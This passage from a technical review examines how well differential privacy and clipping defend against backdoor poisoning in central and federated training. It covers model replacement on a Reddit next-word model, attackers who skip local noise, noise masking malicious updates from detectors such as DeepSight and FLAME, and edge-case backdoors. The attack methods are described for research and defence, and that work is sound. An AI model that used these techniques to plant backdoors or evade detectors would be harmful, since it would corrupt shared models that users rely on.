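*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that the worst-case dataset was unnecessary. The auditor used ordinary training data, inserted a gradient at every step and observed every update. With a proven ε of 8, the measured ε was between 5.80 and 6.40 on CIFAR-10 and the shopping records, using the same kind of confidence interval as the 2020 audit. The audit needed two training runs instead of thousands, because each step provided an observation and the known Gaussian shape of the noise made it possible to estimate the probability of rare events from common ones. When the auditor could only add one image at the start and look at the finished model, the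 highest measured ε was about 1.6, and it was far lower on other models and data.

Their method also finds programming mistakes. They deliberately clipped gradients after averaging them, whereas DP-SGD clips before averaging. The program reported ε = 1.27, but the audit showed that ε was above 35. Developers who rely on DP-SGD to defend against poisoning have the same reason to check their code as those who rely on it for privacy.

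Later work narrowed the gap for auditors who see only the finished model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from worst-case parameters, and *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the resulting bounds as much tighter. Cebere and colleagues let the auditor inject gradients planned in advance.

Many of these later figures are too high. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, point out that several audits chose the threshold using the same models they then used to calculate the bound, so some of the apparent separation is luck. In simulations with a known true answer, this overstated the bound in up to 19.4% of audits that claimed a 5% error rate. The 2020 audit avoided the problem by training new models after choosing the threshold.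 Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their bounds were technically invalid for this reason, but followed what had become common practice.

Dorseuil and colleagues reran the audits and recomputed the bounds with valid methods, averaging over 16 repetitions.

| What the auditor can do | Proven ε | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add poisoned records, see the final model (2020 audit) | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
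| Insert gradients, see every update (2023 audit) | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Insert gradients, see only the final parameters | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Add a record, worst-case starting parameters, see the final model | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The main finding still holds at these settings, where a powerful auditor can show that the true ε is at least two thirds of the proven one. It is less certain where privacy is strong. At a proven ε of 1, the valid bound for the 2023 audit was 0.04, down from 0.54. Part of each drop comes from the valid methods being conservative, not from the earlier bias.

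A better proof for a single record is therefore unlikely to improve backdoor certificates much at the same noise level. Improvements have to come from analyzing several poisoned records together more carefully, as Saxena and colleagues did, or from limiting what the attacker may do.

### A measurable shift and a working backdoor

The audits show that training can satisfy its privacy guarantee and still respond measurably to a few poisons. In the 2020 table, the measured value of 0.75 at a proven ε of 4 must have come from one, two or four poisons, because eight can't give more than 0.57. Ignoring the small effect of δ, poisoned models then passed the test at least 2, 4.5 or 20 times as often as clean ones, respectively, and the guarantee allows all three ratios.

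But passing the test requires much less than obeying a trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean models give the attacker's label a probability of about 2% on the poisoned point and poisoned models about 3%, with little variation between runs. A threshold at 2.5% would separate the two groups almost perfectly and produce a high measured ε, yet no model would ever output the attacker's label. The auditor also has advantages that an attacker lacks, such as hundreds of models to compare. The poisons designed for the 2020 audit were identical copies of a single point, so the test did not measure whether any behavior spread to other inputs, as a backdoor must. In the strongest 2021 audit, the attacker even set the learning rate to zero, so the model learned nothing.

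Clipping without noise can keep a backdoor's success rate low even when measured privacy loss is high. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 CIFAR-10 models with clipping alone, half of them with one planted image. The measured privacy loss ranged from 23.4 at a clipping bound of 0.1 to 41.0 at a bound of 10, and the highest value their method could report was 44.0. Values this large are extrapolated well beyond what direct counting over 2,000 models can show. They concluded that clipping alone gives no privacy. Yet clipping alone kept the success rate of Du and colleagues' four-pixel backdoor below 0.5% on MNIST.

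A highly effective backdoor can also produce a very small measured ε. Gao and colleagues' checkerboard patch, planted in 500 photographs, worked 99.90% of the time after DP-SGD. If clean models gave the attacker's label to 1% of the patched images, the audit formula would give a measured ε of ln(99.9)/500, or about 0.009.

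## Federated simulations with noise added by the server

In central training, an attacker can supply poisoned examples, but the developer's code turns them into gradients. In federated training, a malicious client runs that code itself and can send the server any update. Clipping is therefore more important than in the central experiments, because only clipping limits how large that update can be.

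### How one client overwrites an averaged model

A server that averages m equally weighted updates divides each by m, and a malicious client can undo the division by multiplying its update by m. This works best late in training, when the honest clients' updates mostly cancel each other out. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call this attack "model replacement" in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

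One experiment tested the attack on a next-word prediction model trained on the comments of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete an opening such as "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious". One malicious client in one round immediately raised attack success to almost 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary text. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients kept training. When the attacker poisoned the data but did not scale the update, one round had no effect.

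Noise alone cannot stop this attack, because the attacker can scale up the update until it exceeds the noise. In the Reddit simulation, scaling by more than the necessary factor did not reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. Clipping each update to a bound S limits the effect of scaling, because one client can then move the average of m updates by at most S/m. In one test, the update for the pasta sentence had a length of 53.3 after scaling by 80, so clipping at 15 would have shrunk it to about 28% of that length. The attacker then needs more clients or more rounds, and the noise only has to mask a bounded change.

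### Client-level privacy on Reddit comments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested their attack against central differential privacy. They raised the number of clients per round to 1,000, clipped each update and added Gaussian noise to the average. The attacker knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled the malicious updates to fall just under it. The researchers measured attack success after a single round in which the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients.

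The backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Clipping hindered the attack more than noise did. Five of the ten trigger sentences dropped out of the noise test because their backdoors needed updates larger than the clipping bound of 15. With noise of 0.1, the attack success rate was still 25%. Tight clipping bounds and heavy noise defeated the backdoor, but they also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

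A rough calculation shows why the noise was not enough. If all clients have equal weight and 0.1 is a standard deviation, one client can move the average by 15/1,000 = 0.015, so the noise multiplier is about 6.7, which is high by the standards of private training. But 50 attackers who push in the same direction move the average by 0.75, or 7.5 standard deviations of the noise. At the lower noise level of 0.01, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used when they varied the clipping bound, the same push is 75 standard deviations. They give the clipping bounds and noise levels but no ε, so their results can't be matched to a privacy guarantee.

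They call 5% a realistic threat because federated learning accepts untrusted devices, but that share would be hard for an attacker to reach. If 1% of all devices were malicious and the server chose clients at random, a round of 1,000 would contain about ten attackers and almost never 50. To expect 50, an attacker would need to control around 5% of all devices, or 50,000 phones in a federation of a million. However, the test covered only one round. Attackers with fewer devices could take part in many rounds, and the effects of their updates would add up faster than the noise.

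### Norm bounds on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues used a smaller federation and let the attacker take part more than once. They trained on EMNIST handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and the server chose 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s from those same writers, which would help the model unlearn the backdoor.

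Without a defense, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many clients the attacker controlled. Sun and colleagues compared one attacker in every round (3.3% of all clients) with one attacker every ten rounds (0.33%). The backdoor weakened once the attacker's share fell below 1%. It also weakened as the attacker targeted more writers, because the model then had to learn more exceptions.

They then clipped updates to a maximum length of 3, 5 or 10, with one attacker in every round who knew the bound. The attacker trained a backdoored model whose update would stay within the bound after being scaled up by 30, so its length before scaling could be at most 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. According to Naseri and colleagues, attack success fell from 89% to 5%.

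The bound of 3 did so little harm because it rarely affected honest clients. In most rounds, 90% of their updates were shorter than 2. In other tasks, honest updates may not fall so far below the bound. The right bound may also change during training. Honest updates get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound that is tight early in training would be loose by the end. *FLAME* (2021), a later defense that filters updates before it clips them and adds noise, therefore lowers its bound over time.

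A norm bound of 5 did not stop the attack in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so they also added Gaussian noise, which weakened the backdoor further without hurting overall accuracy much. They give the noise a variance of 0.025 in the text, but label a plot of the same experiment σ = 0.025, which would normally mean a standard deviation. If the server adds the noise to the average of 30 updates, a standard deviation of 0.025 gives a noise multiplier of 0.15, while a variance of 0.025 gives 0.95, which is in the range that private training uses.

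They chose these values by trial and offer no rule for setting them.

### Comparing weak and formal privacy

Naseri and colleagues set out to compare these simple defenses with central differential privacy at a stated ε. (The algorithm that Naseri and colleagues print divides the noise by the probability of choosing a client and not by the number of clients chosen. This is probably a slip, since it would make the noise 2,400 times larger on their digit data.)

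Their main experiment used EMNIST digits, divided among 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server chose 24 clients per round for 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was always an attacker. The attacker turned the bottom right pixel of its images white and labeled them 0. The table lists the results, averaged over five runs, with the clipping bounds and noise settings.

| Defense | Clipping bound | Noise | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
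|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 92% | 88% |
| Norm bounding | 5 | None | About 90% | 37% |
| Weak DP | 5 | 0.025 | About 90% | 16% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 5 | Multiplier 1.0 | 83% | 38% |
| Norm bounding | 3 | None | About 90% | 7% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 3 | Multiplier 2.5 | 78% | About 6% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends against backdoors better than norm bounding or weak differential privacy. In their summary, they compare the 6% for central differential privacy at ε = 3 with 37% for norm bounding and 16% for weak differential privacy. But the central differential privacy run used a clipping bound of 3, while the other two used a bound of 5.

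The advantage disappears when the clipping bounds are equal. With a bound of 3, adding the noise changed attack success from 7% to about 6% and lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points. With a bound of 5, attack success was 37% without noise and 38% at ε = 8, and clean accuracy fell by about seven points. Because the noise provided privacy but not robustness on these data, a server that only needed to stop this backdoor would have done best to clip at 3 and add no noise.

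The 16% attack success under weak differential privacy is hard to explain. At the same bound, central differential privacy at ε = 8 added more noise, whether 0.025 is a variance or a standard deviation, yet its attack success was more than twice as high. The code for the two defenses may differ in some detail, or five runs may be too few. The result conflicts with the idea that more noise steadily weakens a backdoor.

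The attack success rates for images probably count only triggered images that the model gives the attacker's label. Naseri and colleagues define the measure more broadly, as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies in any way, but a model that gets 22% of ordinary digits wrong could hardly score 6% by that definition.

### Why the guarantee does not explain the result

A central guarantee of ε = 3 limits the effect of one client that the server selects at random. On average, a client takes part in three of the 300 rounds. The simulated attacker took part in all of them, which corresponds to about 100 malicious clients out of 2,400. Under group privacy, the attack could then become up to e³⁰⁰ times as likely, so the guarantee provides no practical limit.

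The ratio of push to noise supports the same conclusion. If an attacker sends the longest permitted update in the same direction every round, then after T rounds with noise multiplier σ the model has moved by √T/σ standard deviations of the accumulated noise. For 300 rounds and a multiplier of 2.5, that is about seven. The attack nevertheless failed, and just as badly without noise. Honest clients probably counteracted the attacker's short updates, much as correctly labeled images counteracted clipped poison in central training.

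### Photographs, Reddit comments and tweets

On the other datasets, noise seems to have contributed more. For CIFAR-10, Naseri and colleagues gave each of 100 clients photographs from only two classes and had the attacker label red cars as cats. For Reddit, they used 51,548 users and three trigger sentences about London, each with a chosen last word. A fourth task, Sentiment140, was to classify the sentiment of tweets from 660,120 accounts, and the attacker wanted tweets containing "I feel great" classified as negative. The Reddit figures below are averages over the three sentences.

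| Data | No defense | Norm bounding | Weak DP | Central DP | Clean accuracy, no defense → central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% (ε = 2.8) | 84% → 78% |
| Reddit | 81% | 64% | 57% | 43% (ε = 1.2) | 19% → 16% |
| Tweets | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% (ε = 2.2) | 80% → 55% |

On CIFAR-10 and Reddit, all three defenses used a clipping bound of 10, so the comparison is fair. Each increase in noise reduced attack success. On Reddit, noise lowered attack success by about 21 points more than clipping did. However, the backdoor still worked more than 40% of the time, and the model lost roughly a sixth of its accuracy.

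The tweet result is less useful. Central differential privacy used a tighter bound there, 10 instead of 15. The task also has two classes, so a clean accuracy of 55% is only slightly better than guessing, and the low attack success is weak evidence about the defense.

Naseri and colleagues did not report a tighter norm bound without noise on these three datasets. On the digits, lowering the bound from 5 to 3 cut attack success from 37% to 7% without reducing accuracy, and the same might have happened here. On CIFAR-10, a second private model, at ε = 6, used a looser bound of 15 and had 48% attack success and 82% clean accuracy. Clipping at 10 without noise gave lower attack success and higher clean accuracy, so the formal privacy guarantee did not make up for the looser bound.

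*PRECAD* (2021) combines differential privacy with cryptography. In its experiments, a smaller client clipping bound made the model more resistant to backdoors. The privacy noise also increased resistance but reduced accuracy.

The attacker's share of each round also differed between datasets. The server chose about ten clients per round for CIFAR-10 and Reddit, so one attacker made up about a tenth of the round. The attacker's share was a twenty-fourth on the digits and about a hundredth on the tweets. Higher attack success on Reddit than on the digits may therefore reflect the size of the round as much as the kind of data.

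### More attackers

In a second series, Naseri and colleagues increased the number of attackers. For the digits and CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients and included all of them in every round.

With 50 attackers among the 100 clients in the digit task, the backdoor succeeded about 98% of the time without a defense. Norm bounding at 5 reduced this to about 47% and lowered clean accuracy from about 96% to 91%. Adding weak noise reduced attack success by another five points and clean accuracy by another seven. On CIFAR-10, with the same number of attackers, the backdoor succeeded about 85% of the time without a defense, 68% with norm bounding and 60% with weak differential privacy. The server could not have noticed the attack from accuracy alone, since the undefended digit model still classified about 88% of ordinary images correctly even with 90 attackers.

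With 10 attackers, central differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced attack success on the digits from 67% to 20% and clean accuracy from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.8, it reduced attack success from about 58% to 30%, with clean accuracy of about 79%. These results can't be compared with those for 50 attackers, so they don't show which defense works better as the number of attackers grows. On Reddit, with 10% attackers, central differential privacy reduced average attack success on the three sentences from about 82% to 46%.

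The stated ε of 3 for the digits is doubtful in this series. Naseri and colleagues list one set of noise settings for each dataset. In the first series, the server chose 1% of clients at random, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. Here every client takes part in every round, so that benefit disappears. With a noise multiplier of 2.5 and 300 rounds, ε would be about 53 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Unless they used much more noise than they list, these runs measure the effect of a certain amount of noise, not of a strong privacy guarantee.

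Proofs for federations with several attackers also show a limit to adding noise. Xie, Long and colleagues compared two guarantees. The first, a lower bound on the loss the attacker tries to minimize, always improved with stronger privacy. The second, the number of attackers up to which a prediction provably stays the same, improved only up to a point, probably because a very noisy model makes less decisive predictions. This number also fell when clients held more dissimilar data.

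### Why weak differential privacy gives almost no privacy

The privacy loss of weak differential privacy adds up over the rounds and becomes large in the digit experiment. With 24 clients and a clipping bound of 5, one client can move the average by up to 5/24 ≈ 0.21. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the average, this maximum effect is more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 70 for each round in which the client takes part. For three such rounds, simple addition gives 210 and a more exact calculation gives about 165, both too large to be a useful guarantee. If 0.025 is instead the variance, ε for one round is only about 6, and the noise is not so weak.

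Naseri and colleagues confirmed with a privacy attack that norm bounding and weak differential privacy give little privacy protection in practice. They had a malicious client guess whether particular images were in the training data, a task where random guessing is 50% accurate. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, the guesses were 73% accurate without a defense, 72% with norm bounding and 70% with weak differential privacy. Central differential privacy at ε = 5.8 reduced this to 58%, and the model's own accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. A tight clipping bound may therefore be enough to stop a backdoor, but protecting clients' privacy requires adding noise and accepting the loss of accuracy.

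### Deployed systems

Companies use federated learning with central differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty language models that Google trained for Gboard, its phone keyboard, and reports that all of Gboard's neural next-word prediction models had formal privacy guarantees by then. The paper covers privacy and accuracy. There appears to be no published test of a backdoor against this or any other deployed federated system with differential privacy, although the companies may have run such tests privately. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model from outside, but to recover the words that users typed rather than to plant a backdoor.

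Gboard operates at a very different scale from the simulations. One of its typical settings has at least 6,500 clients per round, a clipping bound of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7. One phone can move the average by less than 0.001, and the noise is seven times larger than a phone's maximum effect. Google estimates that the device populations for Gboard's models range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million. If an attacker needed 5% of each round, as in the Reddit test, they would have to control between 40,000 and 830,000 phones. The real threshold could be higher or lower, because Gboard's method correlates the noise across rounds, and none of the three studies tested that method.

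Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against setting the clipping bound at the median length of client updates because it greatly reduced their model's accuracy. Google found a bound near the median workable for Gboard's British English model. An automatic estimate of the median settled near 5, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues then fixed the bound there. A bound near the median shortens about half of all honest updates, so relative to their length it is much tighter than the bound of 3 in the digit experiments.

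However, the server may not be able to enforce the bound when Gboard's training uses secure aggregation, as it did for two of the models. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, so each phone has to clip its own update before sending it. A client that follows the protocol gets the intended privacy guarantee, but an attacker who controls the phone could skip the clipping and go back to model replacement. Sun and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2019. They suggested that clients could attach a cryptographic proof that an update is within the bound, but noted that researchers were still working on making such proofs efficient.

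## Federated simulations with noise added by the clients

Under local differential privacy, users don't have to trust the server with their raw updates, but the defense runs on machines that the attacker may control.

Whether an attacker can avoid adding noise depends on how much of the device they control. Someone who types poisoned text into an unmodified keyboard app supplies bad data, but the app still clips the gradients and adds noise. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can skip both steps and send the server anything. A test of local differential privacy needs to include both kinds of attacker, because noise affects them very differently.

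### Results when every client adds noise

Naseri and colleagues tested local differential privacy on the same four tasks they used for central differential privacy, with one attacker in every round. Each client, including the attacker, ran DP-SGD on batches of 20 examples. The Reddit figures are averages over three trigger sentences.

| Data | Stated ε | Attack success, no defense → local DP | Clean accuracy, no defense → local DP |
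|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 3 | 88% → 10% | 92% → 62% or 69% |
| EMNIST digits | 7.5 | 88% → 47% | 92% → 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 90% → 10% | 84% → 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 90% → 43% | 84% → 79% |
| Reddit | 1.7 | 81% → 48% | 19% → 15% |
| Tweets | 1.9 | 95% → 20% | 80% → 58% |

The paper gives two clean accuracies for the digits at ε = 3, and both imply that the model misclassified about a third of ordinary digits. The remaining 10% attack success may not reflect a backdoor, since a model that makes so many mistakes would label some triggered digits 0 anyway. At ε = 7.5 the model was much more accurate, but the backdoor worked almost half the time.

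Noise from the server gave a better tradeoff than noise from the clients on both image tasks, with slightly lower attack success and 78% clean accuracy on each. On the digits, clipping updates without adding noise did even better. On Reddit, noise from the clients and noise from the server performed about equally well.

Noise added by the clients reduces accuracy more than noise added centrally, partly because each client adds its own. Suppose 24 clients compute gradients for 20 images each. A trusted machine that held all 480 images would add noise once, with standard deviation σC, so the noise in the average gradient would have standard deviation σC/480. If each client adds that much noise to its own sum of 20 gradients, the noise in the average over clients has standard deviation σC/(20√24), or about σC/98, which is nearly five times as large for the same protection of a single image.

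The ε values that Naseri and colleagues report for local noise should be treated with caution. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, they list a clipping bound of 10 and a noise magnitude of 0.01. Their algorithm adds noise to the average over a batch of 20 images, which one image can shift by up to 10/20 = 0.5, or fifty times the standard deviation of the noise. If 0.01 is instead a noise multiplier, one image can shift the average by up to a hundred times the standard deviation. Either way, ε would exceed 1,000 after a single step. The runs therefore show how attack success and accuracy changed with the amount of noise, but not what a given privacy guarantee achieves.

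The defense weakened when there were more attackers. On the digit task, with 100 clients all taking part in every round and 30 of them malicious, noise added by every client cut attack success from 97% to 35% and clean accuracy from about 96% to 70%. With 10 attackers on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from about 58% to 36% and clean accuracy from about 93% to 78%. When 20% of the tweet accounts were malicious, attack success was about 38%, compared with 60% under norm bounding, but clean accuracy on the two-class task was only 57%.

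### When only the honest clients add noise

Naseri and colleagues then let the attackers skip the noise while the honest clients kept adding it. The backdoor succeeded more often than with no defense, and clean accuracy still fell. With 30 attackers, clean accuracy dropped from about 96% to 76% on the digits and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that local differential privacy works only against an attacker who cannot change the algorithm on the device.

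Their explanation is that DP-SGD restricts the solutions a client can reach in training. A client that skips DP-SGD can reach more solutions, so its update can have a larger effect on the shared model.

This explains why an attacker who skips the noise does better than one who adds it. It doesn't explain why the attack works better than it does in an undefended federation, where attackers are equally free to choose their updates. Only the honest clients behave differently in the two cases. Clipping probably shortens their updates, and noise makes them less accurate, so they correct the backdoor less effectively. In an invented example, 30 attackers each push the model toward the backdoor by 1 unit and 70 honest clients each pull it back by 0.5, for a net effect of 5 units against the backdoor. If clipping and noise halve the useful part of the honest updates and the attackers' updates stay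 the same, the net effect is 12.5 units in the backdoor's favor.

Naseri and colleagues did not vary the honest clients' clipping and noise separately, so their experiments don't show which of the two matters more. A cheating attacker usually avoids both. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that clients who bypass the mechanism can skip the clipping as well as the noise, which greatly amplifies their effect. The paper's attacks lower the model's overall accuracy and plant no backdoor, but the same reasoning applies to backdoor attacks.

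Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that cheating pays more under stronger privacy, in a simpler setting. Suppose each of n users holds a value of +1 or −1, and a company wants the average. Each user reports the true value with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the opposite value otherwise, which gives a local guarantee of roughly 2ε. The reports average only ε times the true average, so the company divides by ε to correct for this. That division also magnifies false reports. If m users change their reports from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by

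$$\frac{2m}{\varepsilon n}.$$

With 1,000 users, 10 of them cheating, and ε = 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.2. If the 10 only lied about their values and then randomized honestly, it would move by 0.02 on average. Cheu and colleagues show that no protocol in which each user sends a single message can avoid this factor of 1/ε, and they extend the result to averages of gradients.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to the federated experiments. It covers one round of messages, whereas federated training takes many. It also assumes that each message reveals almost nothing about the sender's data, while the federated version protects only single records within a client's dataset. And a federated server that averages updates has no reason to divide by ε, because Gaussian noise already averages to zero. A related weakness does carry over, because heavy noise makes honest updates long, and the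 server can't impose a tight length limit without cutting them too. A malicious client can then send a noise-free update that is just as long and consists entirely of backdoor.

### Attackers with and without noise on the same task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, compared the two kinds of attacker directly. They divided MNIST among 120 clients so that half of each client's images came from one class, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attackers put a white 8 × 8 square near the top right corner of half their images. Honest clients ran DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 10. The table shows attack success at ε = 5, averaged over five runs, when the server used no other defense.

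| Malicious clients per round | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 40.89% | 88.91% |
| 4 of 30 | 82.31% | 99.85% |
| 6 of 30 | 96.56% | 99.95% |

Clean accuracy was 89% to 92% in all six cases. Skipping the noise more than doubled the success rate of two attackers, but it helped six attackers little because they usually succeeded even when they added it. A stronger guarantee of ε = 1 reduced the success rate of six noise-adding attackers only to 77.27%, and clean accuracy fell to 79.32%.

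The unit of privacy is one image, which explains much of this. If the 60,000 training images are divided evenly, each client has 500, and a malicious client has poisoned 250 of them. The noise multiplier at ε = 1 is about 45, so the noise is 45 times the most one image can contribute. But if one client's 250 clipped poisoned gradients pointed the same way, their sum in a single step would be 250/45 ≈ 5.5 times the noise.

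Adding more noise ruined the model's accuracy before it removed the backdoor. At ε = 0.5, with noise-adding attackers, clean accuracy was 11.35% and attack success was 99.96%. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a model that always answers "1" would score exactly 11.35%. This suggests that the model gave nearly every image the same label, with or without the white square, so the high attack success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

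Li and colleagues found that noise had almost no effect on attack success in tweet classification. Two attackers who added noise at ε = 5 succeeded 93.18% of the time, compared with 95.07% for two who added none, and six who added noise at ε = 1 succeeded 98.90% of the time. Clean accuracy was only about 60% on this two-class task, so the model is a weak basis for conclusions.

### Why noise can hide malicious updates

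Besides relying on noise, a server can compare the clients' updates and discard those that look suspicious, as many backdoor defenses do. Li and colleagues tested six such detectors and found that noise changed which attackers the detectors caught. The table covers six attackers among 30 clients at ε = 5. "Kept" is the share of malicious updates, followed by the share of honest ones, that the server included in its average.

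| Detector | Attackers add noise: attack success | Kept | Attackers skip noise: attack success | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.56% | All | 99.95% | All |
| DeepSight | 95.61% | 100% / 100% | 10.66% | 4% / 100% |
| FLAME | 69.25% | 37% / 59% | 11.36% | 2% / 70% |
| Krum | 77.49% | 36% / 57% | 99.99% | 98% / 42% |
| FreqFed | 12.12% | 7% / 69% | 100% | 98% / 42% |
| MESAS | 79.60% | 88% / 78% | 99.80% | 89% / 95% |
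| FLShield | 82.19% | 37% / 40% | 91.89% | 45% / 44% |

DeepSight, which examines how each client's model behaves on a separate dataset, removed almost all noise-free malicious updates and kept every honest one. When the attackers added noise, it removed nothing. Li and colleagues call this effect masking. They explain that malicious updates are much more alike than honest ones without privacy noise, but that noise makes all updates about equally dissimilar.

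Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and every update has a useful part of length 1. Detectors often compare the directions of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In this example, two attackers' updates have a similarity of 0.9, and an attacker's and an honest client's have 0.3. If each client then adds independent noise of length 10, the similarities shrink to 0.9/101 ≈ 0.009 and 0.3/101 ≈ 0.003, while chance alone produces variations of about 0.01. A detector that compares these updates in pairs can no longer separate the groups. The backdoor still accumulates in the server's average, because the attackers' useful parts add up over clients and rounds while much of the noise cancels.

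The same example shows why Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the others, kept 98% of the noise-free malicious updates and discarded most honest ones. Two noisy honest updates are about 14 units apart, since their noise points in unrelated directions. A noise-free malicious update is only about 10 units from each of them, so it looks like the most typical update in the round.

So masking helped the attackers against only two of the six detectors, DeepSight and FLAME. Against the other four, attackers did better without the noise, most of all against FreqFed, which compares updates by their frequency components. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the server uses can't be sure whether adding noise will help.

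Whether noise hides an attacker also depends on the amount of noise. When attackers added noise, FLAME held attack success to 13.21% at ε = 10 but only to 69.25% at ε = 5. FreqFed held it to 12.12% at ε = 5 but only to 60.68% at ε = 1, even though the stronger noise had weakened the undefended backdoor. In these cases, more privacy made the attack more successful because the added noise impaired detection more than it weakened the backdoor. The distribution of data across clients matters too. When every client had a random mix of digits, FLAME removed nearly all noise-adding attackers at ε = 5 and cut their success to 11.04%, while DeepSight left it at 90.74%.

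Li and colleagues also show that malicious clients who coordinate can be about as effective as those who skip the noise, while remaining hard to detect. The coordinated attack's success rate averaged 90.3% against the six detectors across the four datasets.

### What the countermeasures cost

The simplest response is to use less noise. At ε = 10, FLAME and FreqFed both held the attack success of noise-adding attackers to about 13% or less, with clean accuracy of 89% and 91%. But less noise weakens the privacy guarantee, which is the reason clients add noise. It also didn't help DeepSight, where attack success remained at 97.35%.

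Tighter clipping reduced clean accuracy more than it reduced attack success. Li and colleagues lowered the clipping bound from 10 to 1 at ε = 5, with six noise-adding attackers and no detector. Attack success fell from 96.56% to 72.31%, and clean accuracy from 89.14% to 61.61%.

Adding central noise on top of the local noise was worse. Against coordinated attackers on MNIST, it reduced attack success from 99.91% to 42.45%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%, roughly the level of random guessing. In this setup, honest updates carry both kinds of noise, while malicious updates carry only the server's. When Li and colleagues instead had the server discard updates at random, clean accuracy fell more noticeably than attack success.

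They also considered a submission deadline, since coordination takes time. For one image model, they estimated that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds per round and a coordinating client about 6.7. A cutoff between the two would work only if all clients had similar hardware and connections. Real phones vary in both, so a strict cutoff would exclude honest users with slow ones.

All six detectors need access to individual updates, so they can't be used with secure aggregation. A company that uses secure aggregation to minimize what the server learns from each user therefore can't use them to find attackers who don't add noise.

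LDP-FL, one of the protocols that Wang and colleagues studied, makes cheating harder by having every client report each parameter as one of two permitted values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true parameter. The server can reject any other value, so an attacker can't send an arbitrarily large one. The attacker can still choose between the two values without randomness, so the format limits how large a false value can be but does not enforce the noise.

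Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing honest randomization, for instance through software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved program. Cryptographic proofs could serve the same purpose. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a scheme that checks whether a program used the stated noise and privacy budget. The main obstacle is that common privacy mechanisms are hard to express in a form that such proofs can handle.

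Either method would make attackers add the noise they would otherwise skip. In Li and colleagues' MNIST tests with 30 clients, that would cut attack success from about 89% to 41% with two malicious clients, and from nearly 100% to about 97% with six. With six, it would also remove the difference that DeepSight and FLAME used to find the malicious clients.

The test conditions favor the attacker. Six of 30 clients is 20% of each round, and an attacker in a large federation would struggle to control even 5% of all clients, the smallest share Li and colleagues tried. The tasks are also small. On CIFAR-10, they chose a weak privacy guarantee of ε = 20 to preserve accuracy, yet in one series without extra defenses their model classified only about 27% of ordinary photographs correctly. Their clearest results therefore come from handwritten digits, which a small network can learn despite a lot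 of noise.

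## Federated attacks designed to survive clipping and noise

Clipping stopped several of the simulated backdoors with little or no added noise, probably because honest clients corrected the shared model faster than a clipped attacker could change it. An attacker who knows about the defense can therefore look for a backdoor that honest clients will not correct.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have

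In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors on natural but unusual inputs, which they call edge cases. They taught an image classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so honest clients have no photographs to teach the model the correct label. The attack weakened in all five of their tasks when honest clients were given some of the edge cases with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

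In the photograph task, the server chose 10 of 200 clients per round and clipped updates to a length of 2. One attacker took part in every tenth round, contributing 1% of all updates. Clipping slowed an attacker who could only poison data and otherwise trained normally, but the attacker still planted the backdoor by taking part repeatedly. An attacker who controlled the training code could keep each update within the bound.

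Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why clipping may not exclude a backdoor. Suppose that changing each of n unusual inputs by a distance of at most r would make a clean model give the attacker's labels. Then there is a change to the weights W of a single layer that makes the model give those labels on the unchanged inputs and leaves its output on all other data as it was. The size of this change is at most

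$$\lVert W-W'\rVert\;\le\;\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\rho},$$

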